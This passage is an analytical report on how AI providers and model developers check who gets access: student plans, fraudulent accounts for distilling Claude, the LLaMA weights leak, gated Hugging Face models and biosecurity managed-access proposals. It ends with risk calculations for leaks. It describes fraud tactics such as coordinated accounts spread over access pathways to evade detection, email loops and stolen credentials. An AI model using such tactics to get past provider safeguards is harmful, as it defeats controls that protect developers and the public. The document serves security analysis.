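Most of this evidence appeared only after the accounts were open. Anthropic gave the example of a harmless-looking request for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. A company that hosts its model can see this pattern, which no check of a student card could reveal.

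As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99%. A 90% cut lets out ten times as much data as a 99% cut. These figures don't measure how many fraudulent sign-ups were caught, because a defense can make an account less useful to a distiller without identifying it as fraudulent.

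### What GitHub changed in 2026, and why

GitHub cut back its AI coding assistant, Copilot, several times in 2026, once in response to abuse. The other cuts affected students, and GitHub gave different reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Who was affected | GitHub's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New Student plan with fewer models to choose from | Students | Sustainability |
| April | Free trials of Copilot Pro paused | Anyone on a trial or wanting one | Abuse of the trial system |
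| April 20 | New sign-ups paused for Student, Pro and Pro+ | New students and new paying customers | Service quality and reliability |
| June 24 | Automatic choice of model only | Students and users of the free plan | Simplification |

In March, GitHub stopped letting students pick some of the most capable models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, according to Roboin Blog's *GitHub removes manual model selection from Copilot Free and Student plans* (2026). GitHub said the new plan would let it build a "long-term, sustainable" service for students, but didn't mention fraud.

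A few weeks later, GitHub (2026) reported "a significant rise in abuse of our free trial system" and stopped new Copilot Pro trials while it investigated, then suspended existing ones on April 13. Copilot Pro is the ordinary paid plan, and GitHub offered the trial to new users in general, so the abuse is not evidence of how well GitHub verifies students.

The sign-up pause on April 20 affected both students and people who wanted to pay. GitHub (2026) said it was protecting the service for existing customers. Programmers had begun using Copilot for long sessions in which AI agents work on their own, and a GitHub vice president, Joe Binder, wrote that "a handful of requests" could now cost more than the plan's price (The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics*). Sign-ups began to reopen in June, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups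 are reopening* (2026), which did not mention trials.

The last change, announced in GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026), left students with whichever model the software selects. Roboin Blog suspected that GitHub was trying to make Copilot more profitable, which seems plausible given what Binder had said about costs.

Binder's remark was about legitimate users, but it also applies to fraud. If a student can use more computing in an afternoon than a month's subscription pays for, an impostor can too. Unlike a $100 credit, a flat-rate AI plan without tight limits can therefore cost its provider more than its list price.

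### Caps, rechecks, regional limits and bans

A usage cap limits the loss from fraud without identifying anyone. Copilot's Student plan includes 200 AI credits a month and Copilot Pro includes 1,000, according to Roboin Blog. Pro cost $10 a month in April, so at that rate the student allowance is worth about $2 a month, or $24 a year, and a reseller could hardly charge much for it. The drawback is that honest students get the same small allowance.

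Rechecking eligibility limits how long a wrongly approved user keeps access. Microsoft lets students renew their Azure subscription annually, and JetBrains renews its free licenses once a year. Google requires students to remain eligible for the whole free year, but its terms set no date for a second check. If a program rechecked monthly and caught an ineligible user at the first recheck, it would lose about $20 of a $240 subscription.

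A monthly recheck works only if the evidence has changed. It would catch someone using a stolen account whose owner had since changed the password, or a ghost student whom the college had removed. It wouldn't catch Ruth if the program used an email loop. Frequent checks also wrongly reject more real students. If each check had an independent 2% chance of refusing a real student, about 22% of real students would be refused at least once over 12 monthly checks.

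Regional limits are cruder. Google varies its student offer by country and excludes a few places, including Canada and Hong Kong. The AI coding tool Cursor limits its free year to students in the United States with a .edu address, according to its *Student Verification FAQs*. Neither company attributes these limits to fraud, and licensing, cost or local law could also explain them. Turning away a student in Germany isn't strictly a false rejection, because Cursor's program was never open to that student.

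Such limits also create customers for resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that sell access to leading AI models, attributes the market partly to regional restrictions and partly to prices that individual researchers and students can't afford. Some buyers may be genuine academics who would qualify for an official program if they lived elsewhere.

Cursor has also tried to stop people from transferring approvals. Each email address can be verified only once, and it must match the address on the Cursor account. This makes an approval hard to resell, but it also causes trouble for some students. A student at the University of Texas at Austin reported verifying with one alias, opening the account with another, and never receiving the discount, even though both aliases delivered to the same inbox. Another student reported verifying while logged in to a friend's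 account, after which neither of them could use the discount.

Bans and revocations come last, when a company decides it approved someone by mistake. In 2025, users of Cursor's forum reported emails revoking their student discounts for suspected fraud. One, in the thread *Student Discount*, said he was enrolled at Korea National Open University and had proved it with an official document. Khang Minh, in *International Students Losing Verified Discounts*, said he lost his discount while at a university in Vietnam, with no evidence offered and no chance to appeal. Another user blamed the resale of fake student credentials in China. These are individual claims, and some people who complain about being banned for fraud did commit it. But companies also revoke access on suspicion, so revocation wrongly rejects some eligible people, in addition to those rejected when they apply. Losing a benefit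 is probably more upsetting than never getting it.

### Why programs can live with most of it

In the invented example of 1,000 uploaded documents, the strict setting stopped 30 more forgeries than the lenient one but also refused 72 more real students. If each false approval costs the company $100, the strict setting saves $3,000, or about $42 for each additional student refused. If each costs $240, it saves $100 for each additional student refused. A company that runs a student offer to win future customers could reasonably prefer the lenient setting, especially since its real losses are usually below list price.

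The calculation holds only if the provider can limit each loss, as Microsoft and Google can. Neither company needs to catch most fraud at the start to control its total losses, provided that nobody can open thousands of accounts at once.

It also covers only the provider's losses. In 2024, an Iranian hacking group that Microsoft calls Peach Sandstorm ran the servers controlling its malware on fraudulent Azure subscriptions. The group obtained the subscriptions with compromised education-sector accounts, according to the security company Netskope (2024). The hackers targeted organizations including American government bodies and oil and gas companies. A control server needs little computing power, so the cloud bill would be a poor measure of the harm. Microsoft shut the servers down and notified the affected organizations.

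Distillation has the same problem. Even if Anthropic closes a fraudulent account within minutes of detecting it, the developer keeps every answer already collected and can keep training on them.

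## How affiliation has been used to control access to model weights

Anthropic could stop a fraudulent account from collecting more answers. A developer that shares model weights can't cut off access once they have been downloaded, so its control depends on the request form, whoever reads it, and the applicant's promises. Such forms are the exception in biology. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers typically release specialized biological models with open weights, which anyone can download.

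### Meta's LLaMA in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, in February 2023. The company said it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, to people affiliated with organizations in government, civil society and academia, and to industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in an online form, and the license allowed only noncommercial research. Company laboratories could apply, so a university address can't have been a strict requirement.

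On March 3, about a week after the announcement, a link to a torrent of the model spread from the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A torrent lets people download a large file from one another's computers. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's GitHub page "to save bandwidth" and attached Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process.

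A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people "have tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta didn't say whether this meant lying on the form or ignoring it and using the torrent.

The most detailed account of the source of the LLaMA leak comes from an interview transcript with Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher (shawwn, 2023). In the partly downloaded torrent, Presser found a working download link that Meta had apparently sent to the leaker. Presser concluded that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could probably match the link to a name. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, and that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days.

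Meta may therefore know whose request it was, but nobody seems to have publicly identified the leaker. In June 2023, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. Meta does not seem to have answered publicly.

The leaker could have been a genuine researcher who broke the license, an impostor with a false affiliation, or someone who got hold of an approved researcher's link. If it was a genuine researcher, even a perfect affiliation check would have approved the request. The case shows uncontrolled copying of model weights, but it isn't evidence of affiliation fraud.

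Meta could do little after the leak. It disabled the leaked link within two hours of Presser publicizing it, but about 90 minutes later Presser had put a complete copy on another company's servers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it.

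Meta has since moved away from selecting researchers and releases later Llama models under what it calls a community license. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, researchers, universities and government agencies can still ask for case-by-case consideration if the license prohibits their planned use or they are unsure whether it does.

### The AlphaFold 3 request form

Google DeepMind's form asks for more information than Hugging Face's standard form, but applicants self-report nearly all of it. The table lists each field on DeepMind's form and what it can establish without further checking.

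| What the form asks for | What the answer can establish |
|---|---|
| Organizational email address | Control of that inbox, since the download link goes there |
| Google account address | Which account may open the download |
| Full name and country of residence | Only what the applicant claims |
| Name and country of the non-commercial organization | Only what the applicant claims |
| Address of the organization's public website | That the organization appears to exist |
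| Whether the applicant will give colleagues access to the weights | Only what the applicant intends |

The form doesn't ask for a student card, a supervisor's name or a description of the research. Applicants whose organization has no website can give a LinkedIn page or an official company listing instead. This helps small institutes, but a LinkedIn page is weak evidence that an organization exists, and neither page shows that the applicant works there.

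Google may check the answers in ways it doesn't describe. It grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to respond within two to three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days. That would be enough time to look for someone on a staff page, but often too little to get an answer from a university office.

The university has no formal part in the decision. Boston University says its computing staff can't help with the form or intervene if Google rejects a request. The University of Münster's *AlphaFold* guide says the same, and adds that the download link goes to the address in the form's first email field. The check is in effect an email loop plus a discretionary decision by Google. Ruth could receive the link at her old university address if nobody at Google looked further. She could then open the download with a personal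 Google account, which her university couldn't close.

Applicants promise to use the weights only for non-commercial work and not to use the model's predictions to train a similar model. They may not publish the weights or share them outside their organization. Google may keep its record of the request and download for an extended period, even if the applicant deletes their Google account.

Universities differ in how they share the weights internally. Boston and Münster tell each researcher to request a personal copy. Michigan State University's *AlphaFold3* page says researchers can instead ask the university's computing staff for access to an institutional copy and accept the terms there. Google then relies on the university to decide who may use the weights. The staff probably know better than Google who works at Michigan State, but their errors are also harder for Google to detect.

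The terms for the code are now looser than those for the weights. The request form still describes the code as licensed for non-commercial use, but Google DeepMind's project page lists it under the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. The same page says people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google.

DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3 at least partly to protect commercial interests. It first offered the model only through a web server, which prevented scientists from predicting how proteins would behave in the presence of potential drugs. The company said this struck the right balance between research access and protecting commercial interests, according to the *Nature* report that Human Progress reprinted. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, uses the model to discover drugs. DeepMind agreed to release more after scientists complained that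 they couldn't reproduce the results.

DeepMind also considered safety. It had been studying the possible effects of its research on biosecurity since 2020, according to *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024). But the "key things to know" on the request form concern commercial use, rival models and sharing, although a separate prohibited-use policy also applies. A form that mainly keeps out companies can work reasonably well with modest proof of affiliation, because an established drug company risks its reputation and money by lying, but those risks may not deter someone planning to cause harm.

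Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) restricts the weights of AlphaGenome, a model that interprets DNA sequences, to non-commercial use. Unlike the AlphaFold 3 terms, which have the same restriction, it lets recipients pass the weights on. Anyone who does so must include the terms and ensure that the new recipient is a non-commercial organization, but the terms do not prescribe a way to check affiliation. If Google terminates someone's rights, that person must delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "to the extent feasible", although it has limited power over files on other people's computers.

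### Gated models on Hugging Face

Many smaller research groups use Hugging Face's gating system instead of building their own. By default, the system approves requests automatically, so the developer can see who downloaded the model but doesn't choose who gets access. The developer can instead require manual approval and decide on each request.

In either case, the developer can download a list showing each user's account name, full name (as given on their Hugging Face profile), email address, request status and request time. Developers can add text boxes, dropdown menus and checkboxes to the form, for example to ask for an employer or a promise of non-commercial use. Hugging Face passes on the answers, but its documentation doesn't describe any check of whether they are true.

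On Hugging Face, access to a gated model is always granted to an individual, not an organization. A developer can check applicants outside Hugging Face and have a program send it the decisions, as Meta did for the initial release of Llama 2. The word "gated" on a model's page therefore gives very little information about how carefully anyone checks applicants.

The Mahmood Lab uses one of the stricter affiliation checks for its pathology model, UNI. Applicants must confirm an institutional email address with Hugging Face and make it the primary address on their account. The lab denies requests from personal addresses such as Gmail. It may also refuse people who abbreviate their name, don't spell out their affiliation or use an email domain the lab doesn't recognize. Colleagues at the same institution must register separately.

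Hugging Face confirms the applicant's email address for the lab by sending a message to it and requiring a response. The other requirements make the form more complete and the stated affiliation easier to compare with the address, but they don't show that the applicant still works at that institution. An alias in another researcher's name, like those the fake conference reviewers used, could match every field on the form.

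The lab has limited time to check requests further. In shenxiaochen's *How to get approval?*, a user asked why the lab had refused a request. A lab member replied that the user had applied with a private address and that the lab had "hundreds of requests". The user said the account also had an institutional address. If so, the lab refused the request because of which address was listed first.

A similar false rejection happened with Virchow, another pathology model. In *Access Rejected*, Narminio, a postdoctoral researcher, reported being refused because the account's email didn't match the institution's. Changing the address wasn't enough, because Hugging Face doesn't let a rejected user submit another request. The model's team approved the researcher after a public appeal. Two individual reports don't establish how often such rejections occur, but both concerned an account setting that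 has little to do with whether someone is a researcher.

Some teams still approve access to new models manually. *Request access to Paladin* says the Paladin team reviews every request for its pathology model by hand. A person can notice an implausible research plan that email verification would miss, but none of these groups seems to have published how often its reviewers catch one.

### Proposals for researcher-only weights

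Several proposals from 2026 would use similar checks to control access to models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Wrongly approving an applicant for one of these models could be far more serious than a breach of a non-commercial license.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), divides models into four levels of risk. Carter and Butchello developed the scheme through interviews with developers, funders and other experts, followed by a workshop. The table gives their rules for releasing a full model, including its weights.

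| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Such users with a reason to need it |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Such users with a specific project that requires it |

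The proof required increases with the level, from none to documents about a particular project and evidence of institutional oversight. Carter and Butchello draw on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers, which includes checking institutional affiliation and membership in the scientific community. They would set easier terms for access through a hosted service, and they want the criteria to accommodate legitimate researchers in unusual circumstances.

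They don't rate AlphaFold 3, but it seems similar to their example of a very low-risk model, which they would make available to everyone. If that comparison is right, biosecurity alone would hardly justify the request form for its weights.

Carter and Butchello's licensing rules also become stricter with risk. Recipients of a level 2 model could share it with other legitimate users, while recipients of level 3 and 4 models could not share them at all. For the riskier models, Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature instead of a click. A signature may make people take the agreement more seriously, but it can't prevent copying. The two also suggest keeping the weights on protected computers that don't allow downloads.

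Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose shifting the checking to universities and other research institutions. They model this on the "know your customer" rule, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities. A researcher would apply through an institution, which would confirm the person's identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The developer would accept endorsements only from institutions it trusted, and might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee or a good compliance record. The developer would also refuse people on government sanctions lists.

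Requiring institutions to vouch for applicants would close the most obvious gap in the AlphaFold 3 form, which is that nobody at the university confirms what the applicant says. Ruth's application would fail as soon as someone looked up her current role. Visiting scholars and independent researchers could still apply if an institution sponsored them and took responsibility for their conduct. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused models could lose access for all its researchers.

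The proposal depends on institutions knowing the people they endorse. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training and ethics review. That is plausible for an established laboratory, but an online college that has enrolled ghost students may know almost nothing about some of its members. An endorsement from a biosafety officer who has met the applicant would be much better evidence than one generated from the enrollment database.

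The rest of their plan doesn't transfer well to downloaded weights. Besides the institution's endorsement, they want the developer to screen the model's output and watch for behavior that doesn't fit the stated research. Both measures require hosted access. After a download, the endorsement and the threat of losing access are all that remain, and the threat works only if someone discovers and traces the misuse.

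*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of advanced general models could grant downloads "only to credentialed researchers" when a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific benefits. It also warns against relying on license terms, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite an explicit prohibition.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes secure research environments for the data used to train biological models. Researchers and their institutions would both sign agreements about use. Researchers would need more than a password to log in, and one of the more sensitive tiers would add identity accreditation and physical security keys. These controls would make a stolen password less useful, but they cover access to data, not to finished weights.

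None of this is yet standard practice. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests AI models should refuse, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted answers under institutional oversight. It notes that nobody has systematically deployed affiliation-based verification for AI biosecurity. The obstacles it lists are credential sharing, spoofing, uneven oversight and the difficulty of verifying intent. A month after NTI published its framework, Jaime Yassif wrote that the organization would next define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

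An affiliation check protects a model only while outsiders can't build an equivalent. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited public information. If they can, someone a developer correctly refuses could still obtain similar capabilities.

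## What the fraud rates imply for releasing weights

No developer seems to have published how many fraudulent requests for model weights it receives, or how many it stops. Estimating the risk of releasing weights through a request form therefore means assuming some numbers. The estimates can't be more reliable than the assumptions, but they show which numbers matter most and how good a check would have to be.

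### Why the first leak matters most

A company that gives away subscriptions can treat fraud as a running cost, since fifty wrong approvals cost it about fifty times as much as one. With weights, most of the harm can come from the first leak, because once one recipient posts the file, anyone can download it, and refusing the next fraudster achieves very little. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of at least one leak, not the average loss per request.

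Once someone has downloaded a copy of the weights, the developer can't cut that person off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer also can't limit the rate of use or update the safeguards. A host can fix a flaw for all users at once, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, the developer of a downloadable model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt the fix.

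Someone who has a copy of a model's weights needs little else to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how AI companies could protect their weights. It estimated that running a leading model of the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The holder would also need the model's architecture, but that is harder to protect than the weights, and the holder might be able to infer it from them.

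### The chance of at least one incident

The calculation needs four inputs. An "incident" here means that a fraudster whom the check missed either leaks the weights or misuses them.

| Input | Meaning | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Share of requests that are fraudulent | 2% | None; an illustration |
| d | Catch rate | 90% | None; an illustration |
| h | Chance that an undetected fraudster causes an incident | 10%, then 100% | None; it depends on who applies |
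| N | Number of requests | 1,000 | Plausible, since one small laboratory mentioned "hundreds" |

If 2% of requests are fraudulent and the check misses 10% of those, 0.2% of all requests come from a fraudster who gets through. If one in ten of these people causes an incident, each request has a 0.02% chance of leading to one, and a 99.98% chance of not doing so. The chance that all 1,000 requests pass without an incident is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. In general:

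Chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − q(1 − d)h)^N

If every undetected fraudster causes an incident, the chance rises to about 86%. The next table keeps q at 2% and N at 1,000 and varies the catch rate.

| Catch rate | If 10% of undetected fraudsters cause an incident | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 18% | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |
| 99.95% | 0.1% | Just under 1% |

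If every undetected fraudster is dangerous, the check has to catch about 99.95% of fraudulent requests, missing only one in 2,000, to keep the risk under 1%. No published result for document review comes close to that rate. The best detector in Fu and colleagues' smaller test caught 59.4% of fakes. At that rate, even with the milder assumption about h, the chance of an incident is about 56%.

A developer would also struggle to show that its check was this good. To be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 99.95%, it would have to run about 6,000 realistic fraudulent requests through the check and catch every one.

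In theory, accepting 100 requests instead of 1,000 lowers the risk as much as raising the catch rate from 90% to 99%, and it is much easier. RAND recommends that AI companies reduce the number of people with authorized access to weights. Releasing in stages has a similar effect early on, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that it lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt the model at each stage. But the risk grows with the number of accepted requests, and each stage is as irreversible as a full release.

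The number of requests can also understate how many people get access. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), said thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic hosted the model, so the weights didn't leak. If 40 institutions had each downloaded the weights for their staff, N = 40 would have greatly undercounted the people with access.

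### Why a clean list of approved users is little comfort

A developer might look at its approved users instead and ask what share are fraudulent. If f is the false rejection rate, the share is:

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 34% of requests are fraudulent, the share of applications that California's community colleges flagged in spring 2025. Out of 1,000 requests, 340 are fraudulent, and 34 of those get through. The other 660 are genuine, and the developer wrongly rejects 5% of them and approves 627. Fraudsters make up 34 of the 661 approved users, or about 5%.

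A check that cuts the fraud rate from 34% to 5% would be successful for a student discount, but for weights it still leaves 34 copies with people who lied to get them. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 97%.

Under the earlier assumption of 2%, two of the 933 approved users are fraudulent. The list is 99.8% genuine, but the chance of an incident is 18% or 86%, depending on h. Adding honest users would raise the percentage of genuine users without lowering that chance, because both fraudulent users would still have access.

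### One applicant who keeps trying

The calculation so far treats fraud as a background rate, as a shop treats theft, so it poorly describes a group determined to obtain one particular model. Such a group may send only a few requests, but it will keep sending them until one succeeds.

If a fraudulent applicant tries k times and the check catches each attempt independently with probability d, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − d^k.

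| Attempts | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

An attacker who tries ten times has about a two-in-three chance of getting past a check that stops 90% of fraudulent requests. To keep that chance below 1%, the check would have to stop about 99.9% of them.

The two formulas are mathematically consistent. If 1% of 1,000 requests are fraudulent and all undetected fraudsters are dangerous, the first formula gives 63%, close to the 65% for ten attempts by one group. But a developer would probably choose different inputs for each. Ten hostile requests among 1,000 give a fraud rate of 1%. If the model becomes popular and 9,000 more honest researchers apply, the attacker's chance of success stays the same even though the fraud rate falls to 0.1%. Using an average also means treating the ten requests as coming from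 ordinary cheats, most of whom would do nothing terrible with the file. An attacker who wants the weights for a harmful purpose has an h close to 100%.

The nearest documented example is the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic, Moonshot spread its fraudulent accounts over several access pathways, which made them harder to recognize as one campaign. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These groups wanted a model's answers, not its weights, but they adapted quickly and didn't stop when they lost an account.

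The weakest assumption here is that the attempts are independent. If the attacker sends the same forged letter ten times and the check either always catches that kind of forgery or always misses it, ten attempts are no better than one, and the chance of success stays at 10%. A reviewer who connects the attempts may also become more suspicious each time. But an attacker who learns from refusals does better than the table shows. If the catch rate starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points after each attempt, the chance of success over ten attempts is about 98%. The 65% is a reasonable middle figure for an attacker who varies the method but learns nothing from refusals.

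### What the student figures can't tell a developer

There are good reasons not to take q and d from student programs and colleges, even though the available figures come from there. Some of these reasons imply that the figures would be too high, and others that they would be too low.

Most people who cheat on a student offer want a $240 subscription or a financial aid payment, and would have no use for the weights of a protein-structure model. This makes h much lower for them than for someone who submits a false request for weights. q is probably also lower for weights, because a model of tissue images attracts fewer opportunists than free cloud credit does.

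The 34% that CalMatters reported is the share of applications that were flagged, not a measure of proven fraud or of approved students. Using it as q would be a guess, and using it as the fraudulent share of a developer's approved users would be wrong.

The catch rate probably transfers worst to releasing weights. People try harder to get something scarce and valuable, so a check that works on casual cheats may do badly against the few people who matter. Suppose 99 casual cheats and one specialist apply, and the check has a 95% chance of catching each casual cheat but only a 20% chance of catching the specialist. The developer would measure an average catch rate of about 94%, even though the specialist has an 80% chance of getting in.

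Fraud also comes in bursts, as the California figures show, and one group may submit many requests. If all the fraudulent requests in a year come from one group using one method, the check may catch all of them or none. Clustering makes a year with no incident more likely, and a bad year worse, for the same average number of undetected frauds.

A single value of h doesn't distinguish misuse from leaks. A drug company that secretly uses non-commercial weights breaks the license, but nobody else gets a copy. If 10% of undetected fraudsters misuse the weights and only 1% leak them, the chance of a leak in the original example is about 2% rather than 18%. Developers should therefore choose h based on whether they are worried mainly about license violations or proliferation.

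The fraud rates apply only to the programs where they were measured, but the checks would fail in the same ways if they were used to control access to model weights. For example, confirming an academic email address can't distinguish a graduate from a current student, whether the applicant wants a coding tool or a virus model.

### Leaks by people who told the truth

So far, every incident has come from a fraudster. Genuine researchers can leak weights too, and catching more fraud does nothing about it. If g is the chance that a genuine, approved recipient does so, the formula becomes:

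1 − (1 − q(1 − d)h − (1 − q)(1 − f)g)^N

Suppose the check catches every fraudster, and the developer approves only the 931 genuine researchers among the original 1,000 requests. If one in 1,000 such researchers would leak the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 61%. If one in 10,000 would, the chance is about 9%. It falls below 1% only if fewer than one in 93,000 would leak them.

Nobody has measured g for model weights, but there are individual cases. In January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. An affiliation check would have correctly passed this person, because they really worked for the customer.

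UK Biobank is a closer parallel to academic access. It holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers and gives researchers versions without names or addresses. Rory Collins, its chief executive, told participants that researchers go through a "rigorous access review process" and that their institutions sign a contract to keep the data secure. In April 2026, UK Biobank found three listings offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

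UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) traces two of the listings to people who used a registered colleague's account to export the data. One was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee of an approved hospital. They weren't registered on the projects, but apparently both belonged to institutions that were, so they would have passed an affiliation check. UK Biobank relied on the hospitals for these explanations and couldn't verify them independently. The third case remained unexplained. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

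Three listings is few compared with several thousand approved projects. But there may be others, because UK Biobank learned of the first from an anonymous tip, and an independent expert concluded that it might not otherwise have known. Accidental uploads were more common. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, more than 22,000 researchers have used the data, and UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal takedown notices after researchers uploaded datasets to GitHub by mistake. If each notice concerned a different person, about one researcher in 275 has done this.

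That rate can't simply replace g, because researchers usually exposed the data while publishing their analysis code, and a large weights file is probably harder to post by mistake. Some researchers may also have prompted several notices, and others may have gone undetected. But even if genuine recipients leaked weights at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one leak among the 931 would be about 29%.

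UK Biobank's experience also shows that a promise to delete data is worth little without a way to check it. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting their copies. Terms that require recipients to delete model weights, like AlphaGenome's, have the same problem.

### The argument against a sole gate

These calculations support an argument that affiliation shouldn't be the only thing deciding who receives certain weights:

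1. A developer can't take back weights that someone has downloaded.
2. An affiliation check tests whether people belong to an institution, not what they will do with the model.
3. Given many requests or one persistent attacker, a realistic check will probably approve the wrong person sooner or later.
4. For some models, a single leak could do severe harm.
5. Therefore, affiliation should not be the sole gate for those models.

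Hardly anyone disputes that downloads are irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important. That is a reason to check affiliation carefully and to take other precautions too.

There is decent evidence that a form leaves a trail, even though it can't undo a download. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark, and UK Biobank's analysts traced screenshots in the listings to particular projects. However, in one of the three cases, a screenshot pointed to one hospital's project but the dataset on offer came from another's. A trail also deters only people who applied under their own names and have a career to lose, and if the applicant used a stolen account, it leads to the victim.

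It is also hard to deny that affiliation doesn't test intentions, but it is probably still evidence about them. An employed scientist has been through hiring and has colleagues who might notice something odd, so h and g are probably lower for this group than for the public. But they need to be extremely low when a thousand people hold copies. Biological models make the problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that they have no notion of intent and can't refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on external controls. An attacker who gets past an affiliation check therefore gains more from these models than from one that can refuse.

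Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, reach a similar conclusion about the UK Biobank case. They argue that trust-based review before access has limits, and that continued oversight after approval should complement it. This remedy is harder to apply to weights on someone else's computer, because the developer can't observe how they are used.

Even if a check will eventually fail, it can delay a leak for a long time. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive evenly over a year, 2% of them are fraudulent, and every undetected fraudster leaks the weights. Without any check, the first leak comes after 50 requests on average, or about 18 days. With a check that catches 90% of fraud, it comes after an average of 500 requests, or six months. If only one undetected fraudster in ten leaks the weights, the average wait with the check is five years, which may be enough for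 a model that will be outdated in one.

Withholding a model can delay ordinary defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a model of access to show that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get something equivalent. Under the baseline assumptions, a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute through theft, copying or a rival's release after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of such adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders.

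In Commey's model, the rates of separate routes to the same capability add together, so the model gives an estimate of how much a leaky form shortens an adversary's average wait. Suppose the 1.05 years covers only the adversary's other routes, a rate of about 0.95 a year. Leaks through the form every six months on average add a rate of 2 a year, which cuts the average wait from about 12.6 months to about four. If leaks occur every five years on average, the wait falls only to about 10.4 months. A form therefore preserves most of whatever delay exists only if its leak rate is low.

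Opportunistic attackers, by contrast, usually have no substitute for the model, so unrestricted release gives them nearly its full benefit. An affiliation check is most useful against these people because many of them won't bother to fake an affiliation. If the form deters nine out of ten of them from applying, it reduces the risk by the same factor as raising the catch rate from 90% to 99%. This protection lasts only until someone leaks the weights. After LLaMA was shared in a public torrent, casual users could download it without claiming an affiliation.

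Commey compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders, and open release with and without safeguards, and finds that each is the best policy under some assumptions, so the model can't show which is best in general. It also leaves out leaks by the selected defenders, even though a researcher-only release depends on them.

The disagreement about severe harm matters most in practice. At one end, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would bar even approved researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on high-hazard data in its secure environments. Both positions follow if even a 1% chance of a leak is too high, because no known affiliation check could reliably keep the risk that low.

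For models at the other end, a leak would cost the developer some license fees. An 18% chance of a leak may be acceptable there, particularly if a stricter check would refuse more of the researchers the release is meant for. At a 5% false rejection rate, the developer in the example already refuses 49 genuine applicants to stop 18 fraudulent ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that restriction may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect.

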